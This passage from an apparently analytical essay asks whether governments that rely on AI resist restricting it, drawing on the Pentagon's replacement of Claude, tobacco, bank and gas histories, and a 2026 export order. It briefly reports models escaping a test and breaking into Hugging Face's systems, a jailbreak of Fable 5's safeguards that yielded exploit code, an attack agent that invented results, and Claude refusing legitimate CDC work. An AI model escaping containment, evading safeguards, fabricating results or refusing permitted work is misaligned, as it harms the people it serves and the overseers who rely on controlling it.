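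It is also unclear how well the replacements work. In March a contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither man is a neutral judge, because Michael was defending his department's decision and Sankar was defending his company's product.

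One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or connect to an inbox. The portal had never offered Claude, so the gap would have existed without the ban.

Dependence delayed the Pentagon's exit by months but did not prevent it, even during a war. This counts against the view that a government can't drop an AI supplier once its staff rely on the product. Other governments might find it harder. The Pentagon is a very large customer that AI companies compete to supply, and it had the president's order behind it. Anthropic also offered several times to help with the move. A state unemployment office whose supplier went bankrupt might get no help from the old company and little attention from a new one.

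### Dependence on the technology

The Pentagon could stop using Claude because rival models were good enough. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, O'Brien and Toropin report. Cotra's description of the leading models as fairly interchangeable was reasonably accurate here, although staff had to rebuild what they had made with Claude.

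The department's supplier dependence therefore fell, but there is no sign that its technology dependence did, because it mostly replaced one large language model with others. In July, with the removal half finished, its AI portal had almost 1.7 million users, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026). One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work they had not run through AI at least once.

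Requiring all work to go through AI will gradually reduce the department's ability to work without it, even as the number of suppliers grows. Use on this scale does not prove that the department depends on AI.

The seven months therefore can't be used to estimate how disruptive it would be for the Pentagon to stop using capable AI altogether. Under such an order, offices couldn't switch to ChatGPT. They would all be in the position of those that went back to Excel, and Maven's users would have to analyse intelligence with older software and more people. Nobody has tried this, so the disruption hasn't been measured.

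In August the district court noted that government officials were still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. It is harder for the government to stop buying from a company when rivals don't offer an equivalent product.

### Whose limits the Pentagon removed

The purpose of the ban was to get rid of a supplier that limited what the government could do with AI, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's models were no riskier to national security than other companies' models. The ban therefore can't show whether a dependent government would give up an AI system because it was dangerous. It also didn't limit what Anthropic could develop. Unlike the export-control order of June 2026, it didn't limit which users outside government work could have Anthropic's models.

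The episode does show a government that relied on AI resisting limits on its own use. That fits the claim that dependence makes governments less willing to restrict what they depend on, but a simpler explanation is that armed forces don't like suppliers telling them how to fight. The Pentagon might have objected to the same terms from a company whose product it hardly used. Hegseth's January order supports this explanation, because it required every contract for AI services to allow any lawful use, regardless of the seller or how much the department needed the service.

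The appeals court's majority accepted that Hegseth could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An unexpected shutdown is a serious danger only if an operation can't go on without the model, so this argument against limits becomes stronger as the military relies more on AI. Officials could use it against safety rules from Congress as easily as against a supplier's terms.

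The argument had less support in this case than it might have had in others. The district court found that Claude Gov's monitoring could record risk scores but not interfere with the model, and that the two disputed limits were only promises in a contract. The government did have one example of a model refusing legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

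### Buying from several suppliers

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon fell out with the company. He said the leading model changes every month or so, and a military tied to one supplier could be left with a model that had fallen behind. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small AI companies by April. On 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

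There is some evidence that using more than one supplier of language models limits the disruption from a ban. In March, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected the ban to have minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single supplier. Lockheed had a strong incentive to reassure its customer, but its prediction contrasts with the one for Maven, where one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software.

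A second contract helps only if the second model can do the same job at short notice. The department would have to certify both models for the same networks, test them on the same tasks and write its workflows so that either could run them. It would also have to repeat the tests after every model update. An agency that skips this work to save money may hold three contracts and still need months to switch. If staff build everything around the model they like best, they will again depend on one supplier.

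Using several models also doesn't help if they all reach users through one company's software. The Pentagon changed the model inside Maven but kept Maven itself, and Palantir's related contracts with national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* appeared in September 2026, while the department was still finishing the removal of Claude. If the department left Palantir, it might have to replace the data connections, the workflows and the screens that soldiers have learned to use, all at once. That would probably be much harder than changing the model, and the 2026 move did not test it.

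The remedy also affects how easily a government can restrain AI. If a department has a tested alternative, it can drop a supplier with an unsafe model and keep working, so it has less reason to ignore an auditor's warning, but it can just as easily drop a supplier for being too careful. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over its refusal because another company was ready to take over. Suppliers that saw this may ask for fewer limits.

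AI companies would be in a stronger position if they all asked for the same limits. OpenAI said it had sought protections like Anthropic's in its own agreement, which it later had to amend, and more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits. If every company with a good enough model had insisted on these limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel a company by law. Only the few companies that can train a leading model would need to agree, not the chip and software companies that sell to the military.

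Buying from several companies would not protect the Pentagon from a government limit on training stronger models, because Google, OpenAI and xAI would all have to obey it. The Pentagon could keep using the models it already had, but Michael wants several suppliers partly so that the military always has the newest model. An official with that aim would have more to lose from a limit on training than one who only wants a backup supplier.

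## Whether governments restrict what they depend on

The Pentagon did not drop Claude for being dangerous, so older cases are a better test of whether governments restrict harmful things they rely on. American states came to depend partly on tobacco money, every modern government needs banks, and much of Europe heated its homes with Russian gas. In each case, governments had strong reasons to restrict something they could not easily do without.

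### A rule for when governments restrict

Suppose a government restricts something when the harm it expects to avert is larger than the benefits it gives up plus the exit cost:

w × p × D > B + X

D is the damage that could follow if the government does nothing, and p is the chance of that damage. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much officials care about damage that may come after they have left office. B is the benefit the government would give up, and X is the exit cost. The rule assumes that the restriction would prevent the damage completely.

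Suppose the invented benefits agency had bought its AI system in a quiet year and kept all its caseworkers. An auditor warns of a 10% chance that the system is wrongly refusing people on a scale that would do $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but officials give it a weight of 0.8, so they count it as $40 million. Switching the system off for a year would forgo $20 million in savings and cost $10 million in overtime and retraining, a total of $30 million. Since this is less than the harm they count, they switch it off.

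A recession changes three terms. The system now handles twice as many claims at a time when extra staff are hard to find, so turning it off for a year would forgo $60 million. Caseworkers have left, which raises the exit cost to $90 million, mostly hardship for households whose claims go undecided. Ministers are worried about next month's payments, so they lower the weight on later harm to 0.4. The same warning now counts for $20 million against a cost of $150 million, so ministers leave the system on.

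| | Quiet year | Recession | Recession, with strong evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of $500 million damage | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Weight on that damage | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harm as officials count it | $40 million | $20 million | $160 million |
| Benefits forgone | $20 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Exit cost | $10 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Decision | Switch off | Leave on | Switch off |

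Any one of the recession's three changes would have been enough to keep the system on. If the weight alone had fallen, for example, the harm would have counted for $20 million, less than the $30 million cost. But of the three changes, only the one in exit cost reflects dependence. A strained government that refuses to act may be short-sighted, and might have refused even if it had kept every caseworker.

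If the auditor then finds that the chance of damage is 80%, ministers switch the system off during the recession. Strong evidence would probably also raise the weight they give the damage, because damage that people are already suffering is no longer distant. At full weight, the damage would count for $400 million. Governments tolerate more harm from a system they depend on, but a large enough harm still outweighs that dependence.

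Real governments also have milder options than switching a system off. The agency could have a caseworker check every refusal, which might prevent most of the damage for a small fraction of the exit cost. It could also rebuild its fallback capacity before switching the system off.

### How dependence could affect the decision

Reliance on AI most directly discourages restrictions when the person who decides on them would be held responsible for the disruption. A minister who switches off the claims system, for example, has to answer for the unpaid claims. This works only if the official who depends on the AI also decides whether to restrict it. Officials usually have that power over their own agency's software but seldom over national rules. In the invented country, the benefits minister is only one member of the cabinet that discusses the training bill, and the other ministers' departments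 hardly use AI.

Agencies that depend on AI can still argue against restrictions inside government. When a cabinet asks what a rule would cost, the agency that uses the system knows the most about it and has a reason to give a high estimate. A president who hears the same warning from the army, the tax office and the benefits agency may take it more seriously than any one agency's warning deserves.

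Structural power works without any threat. A supplier can also threaten, for example, to withdraw a service or stop a payment, and the government then has to guess whether the supplier means it.

The last route is the loss of staff who can judge the technology. If an agency's specialists have left, it may have to ask the supplier how dangerous the supplier's own product is. Officials who are willing to restrict a system could then fail to do so because their estimate of p is too low. Ignorance could also make them too cautious, so the direction of this effect is less certain than that of the others.

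### Tobacco payments to American states

In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies settled with 46 states over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely, an estimated $206 billion by 2025, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The payments fall when cigarette sales fall, so the states gained a financial interest in the sales of companies they were trying to restrain.

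In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about the risks of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond. KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments* reports that on 27 March the company's general counsel wrote to the states that it was "presently uncertain" whether the company could make its next settlement payment. That payment, about $2.6 billion, was due on 15 April.

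When the letter arrived, the states expected combined deficits of more than $100 billion, according to *Strange Bedfellows, Good Allies*, by the bond dealer FMSbonds. Governments in 17 states had also issued about $19 billion in bonds backed by the settlement, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery*.

The attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to lower the bond. They said they were protecting the states and their citizens, not Philip Morris, and that a missed payment would damage health programmes, including those that discourage smoking. They also told the company they would sue if it didn't pay, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*.

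The day before the payment was due, Byron cut the bond by about half, and Philip Morris paid. An appeals court later ruled that he had no authority to reduce it. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris* reports that the state's highest court reduced the bond again in September and took up the case. In 2005 that court threw out the $10.1 billion judgment.

The company's threat may have been a bluff. Jeffrey Harris, an economist who testified for the smokers, told Byron that Philip Morris could raise its prices to pay for the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*. The states had under three weeks to decide whether to believe the threat, and most chose not to risk that it was real.

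The amount a state stood to lose did not determine its position, though. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. But it was one of 13 states that did not join the brief, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. The attorneys general also had no power over the bond and could only ask a judge to lower it, and the judge's own budget didn't depend on the decision.

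The request was also narrow, since the states did not ask Byron to cancel the damages. They kept restricting smoking, too. At the end of 2000 no state had a law banning smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, but ten years later 25 states did. Most states also raised cigarette taxes, which reduce smoking but bring in money. They were much less keen on prevention programmes, which cost money and also reduce sales. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* says that states "severely underfund" these programmes despite the billions they receive from the settlement and tobacco taxes. Reliance on tobacco money seems to have influenced which restrictions the states chose more than whether they restricted tobacco at all, though legislators with deficits to close might have neglected prevention even without it.

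### Banks after 2008

Governments depend more completely on banks than on any company's settlement payments, because wages, taxes and benefits all pass through banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, other banks stopped lending to each other. On 3 October the US Congress authorised a $700 billion rescue fund, and the Treasury put about $245 billion of it into banks. That month, Britain announced it would invest up to £37 billion in three of its largest banks.

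Governments loosened some rules on banks during the financial crisis. In April 2009, under pressure from Congress, the American accounting standards board relaxed a rule that had forced banks to report large losses on assets they could not sell. This is what the decision rule predicts for a crisis, since a strict valuation might have made more banks look insolvent when that would have done the most harm.

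The stricter rules came once the banks were stable. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and that year regulators from the main economies agreed on the Basel III international banking standards. Basel III raised the amount of the safest capital, mainly shareholders' money, that banks must hold from 2% to 7% of their risk-weighted assets. Banks had until 2019 to comply fully.

The Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, had predicted in 2010 that the planned reforms would leave the American, European and Japanese economies about 3% smaller after five years. A group of central bankers and regulators estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce output by about 0.2%. The two estimates cover different packages of rules, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

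The finance ministries that tightened the rules were the ones that most needed the banks, which counts against a strong version of the third premise. But they had just paid for the failure, so the harm was immediate and certain. The premise fits the period before 2008 better. In 2006 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, praised the country's "light touch" regulation while the City of London was bringing in large amounts of tax.

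The new rules made banks safer and somewhat less profitable while payments continued as before, so governments gave up almost none of the banking services they depended on. A government may find it easy to require safety measures of this kind from an industry it depends on, yet be unable to order that industry to shut down.

As memories of the crisis faded, support for the restrictions weakened. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest federal supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve named the looser rules as one of the causes in its review.

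### Russian gas

Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia in 2021. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many people called for an embargo because the payments helped fund the war, but the German government decided to keep buying. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, describe how it reached that decision and what happened when the gas stopped anyway.

Ministers asked the companies that used the gas what a cutoff would do. The head of the chemicals company BASF said it could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Studies paid for by business groups and trade unions predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%. Moll, Schularick and their co-authors had predicted 1% to 3%, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that using mathematical models this way was irresponsible. He added that nobody he knew in business doubted that whole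 industries would shut down.

The disagreement was mostly about substitution, or how far people can use something else when an input runs short. If factories need gas in a fixed proportion to everything else, a 20% cut in gas cuts output by 20%. Economists measure flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in that case. Moll and colleagues show that raising it to only 0.05 reduces the loss of output from 20% to 2.7%, because gas is a small part of the economy's total inputs.

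The predictions were tested when Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, German gas use was about 20% lower than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%, and gas from other countries replaced much of the remaining shortfall. Output fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production of chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but the losses did not spread through the rest of industry, contrary to BASF's warning. BASF itself could run its largest site on half the usual gas and import ammonia from its American plant.

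Moll and colleagues took part in the debate, so they have an interest in having been right. But Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the shock may have been major for BASF without being major for the whole economy. Hassan also credits good policy, since the government helped households and firms pay their bills while leaving them a reason to save gas.

European governments set aside €651 billion to protect consumers from energy costs between September 2021 and mid-2023, including €540 billion in the European Union (EU), according to the research institute Bruegel. The total covers the whole energy crisis, including price rises that began before the war, so only part of it was due to the loss of Russian gas. Even so, the mild fall in output understates the cost of the cutoff.

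Moll and colleagues calculated that Germany could have stopped buying Russian gas in April 2022 and still got through the winter. From April to August it imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas, equal to 40% of its storage capacity. Its stores were still 65% full when winter ended, so without those imports they would have been about 25% full. An earlier cutoff would have raised prices sooner, though.

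Germany's leaders therefore seem to have relied on an estimate of the exit cost that was much too high, partly because the companies with most to lose had supplied the figures. An official asking whether an agency could manage without AI would probably face the same problem. The earlier figure of 700,000 undecided claims at the invented agency is also likely to be too high, since it assumes that ministers change nothing else. A real government might pay simple claims at once and check them later.

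### The European ban on Russian gas

The EU eventually restricted Russian gas by law, once it needed much less of it. Russia's share of the EU's gas fell from more than 40% before the invasion of Ukraine to about 13% in 2025. On 26 January 2026, ministers approved a ban on liquefied gas from the end of 2026 and on pipeline gas from autumn 2027 (Jones, 2026, *EU agrees on complete ban of Russian gas imports by 2027*).

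Hungary and Slovakia, which still relied heavily on Russian energy, voted against the ban. They could not veto it because the EU used trade and energy laws that require only a large majority. The most dependent governments opposed the restriction, as the third premise predicts, but the other members outvoted them. The law lets the EU suspend the ban for up to four weeks if a member's supply is seriously threatened.

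Gas prices have since tested the policy, rising by 140% between the end of February and early October 2026, during the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still promised to cut Russian gas from 12% of imports to zero by the end of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fossil bill surges by €100b as gas dependence slashed to 12%* (2026). Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026) reports that in November the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, ruled out a return to Russian energy whatever happens in peace talks.

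Buyers have been stocking up on Russian gas before the ban extends to existing long-term contracts for liquefied gas on 1 January 2027. Seventeen cargoes from Russia's Yamal gas plant were due at European ports in November, up from 10 in October, according to Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). If governments keep to the ban through a winter of high prices, that will be good evidence that a restriction can last through a crisis once dependence has fallen.

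### Emergency powers that outlast emergencies

A government may keep relying on something it adopted in a crisis long after the crisis has ended. The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known case for this in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He argued that the government takes on new powers and programmes in a national emergency and shrinks when the danger passes, but not to the size it would have reached without the emergency. Higgs called this the ratchet effect.

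Officials who run an emergency programme want to keep it, and so do the companies it pays. Higgs also argued, in a passage quoted in City Journal's *The Politics of Fear*, that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to obtain it. If that is true of AI, an agency that bought a system to get through a recession will defend it in the recovery, with the supplier's help, even if the agency no longer needs it. New Orleans similarly kept its looser rules on facial recognition after murders fell.

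Higgs reports in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that many economists tend to treat emergencies as passing exceptions and instead explain the growth of government by slower changes, such as an ageing population or a wider right to vote. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule denies that lawmaking in emergencies systematically gives the executive too much power. He accepts that some pressures work that way but argues that others work against them, so the result varies from case to case.

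The dispute is hard to settle. American federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Higgs could still be right, because the claim compares the government with what it would have become without the war, which nobody can observe.

Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic is also mixed. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* found that regulations related to the disease grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% the following year. But the pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures can't show what remained afterwards. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab 2026) recounts that all 50 state governors used emergency powers and that many legislatures then took some of those powers away. Schwab thinks the legislatures went too far. They could take the powers away because they had not been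 the ones using them. Similarly, Hungary and Slovakia could not save the gas trade for themselves.

### Why the outcomes differed

Governments acted most readily where they had substitutes. Europe spent almost four years buying gas from other countries and using less of it before it passed the ban. Governments could not replace their banks, so they regulated them instead. The states had no substitute for the $2.6 billion due within weeks.

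A government's dependence on a single AI supplier resembles dependence on Russian gas, because the supplier can be replaced. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Needing capable AI from any supplier, as in network defence, is closer to depending on banks, and should lead a government towards safety rules and away from shutdowns. Relying on AI can also erode an agency's ability to work without it, whereas Germans did not lose the skills to save energy by relying on Russian gas.

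Visible harm also mattered. Regulators had heard warnings about bank lending before 2008, and Russia had cut off gas to its neighbours before 2022, but governments took strong action only after banks collapsed and Russia invaded Ukraine. The worst dangers that researchers expect from frontier AI are still forecasts, so officials can easily discount them. Countries survived the damage from waiting for proof about banks and gas, but they might not survive waiting until an AI system had escaped human control.

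Who would pay, and how soon, also mattered. The cost of the bank rules fell first on shareholders and was spread over nine years, while a missed tobacco payment would have hit state budgets in the same month. A halt limited to training is more like the bank rules, because the first losses would fall on developers and their investors. However, governments in all three histories had little reason to fear that a rival country would gain power by refusing to follow them, a fear that American and Chinese officials do have about AI.

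Three cases can't show how often dependent governments hold back. People remember these because something dramatic happened, and a government that never restricts its source of income seldom makes news abroad. Lebanon's government owns the country's tobacco monopoly, which aims to expand the market, and in 2019 the finance ministry praised it for a 34% rise in revenue, according to *The Lebanese Regie state-owned tobacco monopoly*. Even the cases here are hard to classify, because the result depends on where the history ends. Germany's history up to April 2022 supports the premise, but extending it to January 2026 brings in the EU's vote, which counts against it.

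## Relying on today's models and relying on the next ones

The fourth premise, that reliance on AI turns governments against limits on frontier development, is the weakest of the four, because a ban on training stronger AI models would not take away anything a government already runs. The EU's gas ban, by contrast, took away fuel that Hungary and Slovakia were burning. Under the decision rule, a training ban has no exit cost for an agency.

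### A ban that leaves existing models running

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how such a ban could work. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Each country would let others check that it was complying. Inference on existing models could continue as long as none of them was "catastrophically dangerous".

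The limit applies to computing power because governments can count chips, whereas nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it.

Barnett expects the most visible harms of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. He also expects dependence to strengthen AI companies' political influence, which would increase dependence and public support for AI. He therefore wants a ban to exempt inference, so that the ban would do less material harm and be politically easier.

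Small training runs would also remain legal. In the invented country, the benefits minister opposed the training bill because the department was counting on a better model that would wrongly refuse fewer people. But the supplier might be able to correct much of that fault by fine-tuning the current model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that fine-tuning a model for a national language or a priority field costs under $10 million, while a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions. If fine-tuning worked, the minister would have hardly any reason to oppose the bill on the department's behalf.

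The limit would have to fall over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate, but only 28 at the fast one. Inspectors could still find 11,000 chips but would have little hope of finding 28. Barnett therefore thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well.

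### When existing models would have to stop too

Restricting AI development while still allowing inference works only if nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either.

Once such a model exists, governments have to control inference, which is much harder because a few chips are enough to run it. Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

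Inspectors might then allow data centres to run only approved models, or look for forbidden work such as designing biological weapons. The hypothetical benefits agency could carry on under inspection if its model was approved. If its model was the dangerous one, it would have to switch to an older model or stop.

Models that help to develop dangerous successors may be the nearest problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may be able to soon (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. This would restrict inference only for AI research, so an agency could keep using the same model to decide claims.

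Sparing inference also requires monitoring that can tell it apart from training. If rival states didn't trust the monitoring, they might demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips. For the benefits agency, that could expose claimants' tax records to a foreign power. Barnett suggests that states might, as a last resort, switch their chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it.

Switching off the chips would disrupt the agency as much as banning it from using AI. Its minister would then have a strong reason to oppose the halt, because the agency depends on AI. So the fourth premise is weak while governments can still impose a halt that leaves inference running, but it could become much stronger if they wait until a dangerous model exists. The monitoring technology is still at the prototype stage.

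### Attackers with newer models

Some government work, most clearly network defence, may need models that keep improving. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although it also invented results that the hackers had to check.

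In July 2026, British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights. They had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. Companies have released stronger models since.

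With gaps this large between models, a defender who had to keep today's model could fall behind an attacker with next year's. Whether a training ban would cause this depends on which countries it covers. If only the United States imposed a ban, Chinese developers could keep releasing stronger models for anyone to download. If China did too, attackers' models would also stop improving, though attackers could still find better ways to use them.

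A joint halt might even favour defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and a halt would give those organisations time to catch up. In July, several of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said afterwards that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

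Much defensive work doesn't need the newest model. Older ones can read logs, review code and help decide which flaws to patch first. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers fixed it before attackers could use it. The AI-run attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. The two authors still say an older model gives defenders "a floor, not parity", because attackers can get around the safeguards on newer ones.

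Network defence therefore gives governments a good reason to resist a unilateral halt to AI development, but a much weaker reason to resist one that also binds the countries where attackers' models come from.

### Military rivals

Armies also compare their AI with their rivals', and the Pentagon wants models that keep up with the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Amodei doesn't mention any public service that relies on AI in making that argument. Rivalry may well explain why governments won't restrain frontier development, but that explanation would hold even if they didn't depend on AI.

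Military use can also obstruct restraint by leaving rival states unsure whether a joint ban is working. States may keep many AI chips in secret military data centres, as Barnett points out, and refuse to let foreign inspectors count them. A government that sincerely wants a halt might therefore be unable to agree to one.

Satellite images and records of power use could replace some inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties, despite deep distrust.

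### Growing caseloads and investors' expectations

An agency with more claims to decide can usually run more copies of the model it has, but it is more likely to be limited by its staff. In the invented agency, 600 caseworkers each process 1,700 claims a year, 1.02 million in total. If claims rose to 1.5 million, the agency would need about 280 more caseworkers, or a better model that let each of the current 600 process 2,500.

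Hiring would solve the problem, so the agency doesn't depend on the better model. But a finance ministry that had counted on a smaller staff would prefer the model, so it might oppose a training ban.

Investment creates a more direct link between existing models and future ones. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the leading developers' borrowing far exceeds their earnings, so they depend heavily on market confidence. If a training ban destroyed that confidence, the company running an agency's current model might fail. A minister who cared only about next month's payments would then have a reason to oppose the ban.

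If a supplier failed, its service would not necessarily end. Woodward and Rogoyski think another company would probably buy a failing developer, although prices could change. A ban would also spare developers a training cost that has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

A government can protect itself by keeping a model's weights and enough chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. The government could then keep its services running through a training ban, even if the supplier went bankrupt.

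### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American export-control order of June 2026 interrupted the use of finished models but did not restrict training, which is the opposite of what a training ban would do. It applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer networks.

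Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials, who were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*).

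| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
| 19 June | Some analysts at the National Security Agency learned that they would lose Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | The department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls |
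| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models for Americans too. Its other models remained available.

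The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, was among the users that lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the loss could disrupt some of the agency's work, although the NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions. A US official said that the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost the model because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

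The administration was therefore willing, at least for a few weeks, to restrict a model that its own intelligence staff were using. But Project Glasswing had begun only in April, and officials were still testing what such models could do for them. The NSA had presumably looked for weaknesses by other means a few months earlier. The order shows that a government may restrict a model it uses, but it is a poor test of whether a government would restrict one it depends on.

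### Why the government reversed the order

Anthropic responded to the order by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways to bypass the safeguards.

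In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. After lifting the controls, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government technology publication MeriTalk also linked the decision to the new safeguards and closer cooperation.

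No source shows that agencies' reliance on the models influenced the reversal. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5, which might suggest that it did, but approved organisations were also less likely to misuse Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that this order mirrored Anthropic's original release, which began with a select group.

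The danger may also have been smaller than officials first thought. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. The company stood to benefit from that result. But if the finding was correct, the order prevented little harm, and officials had good reason to lift it even if no agency needed the models.

The order did not apply to training, so the government's willingness to cut off its own analysts for a week or more is no evidence about how it would treat frontier development.

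### Government access before release

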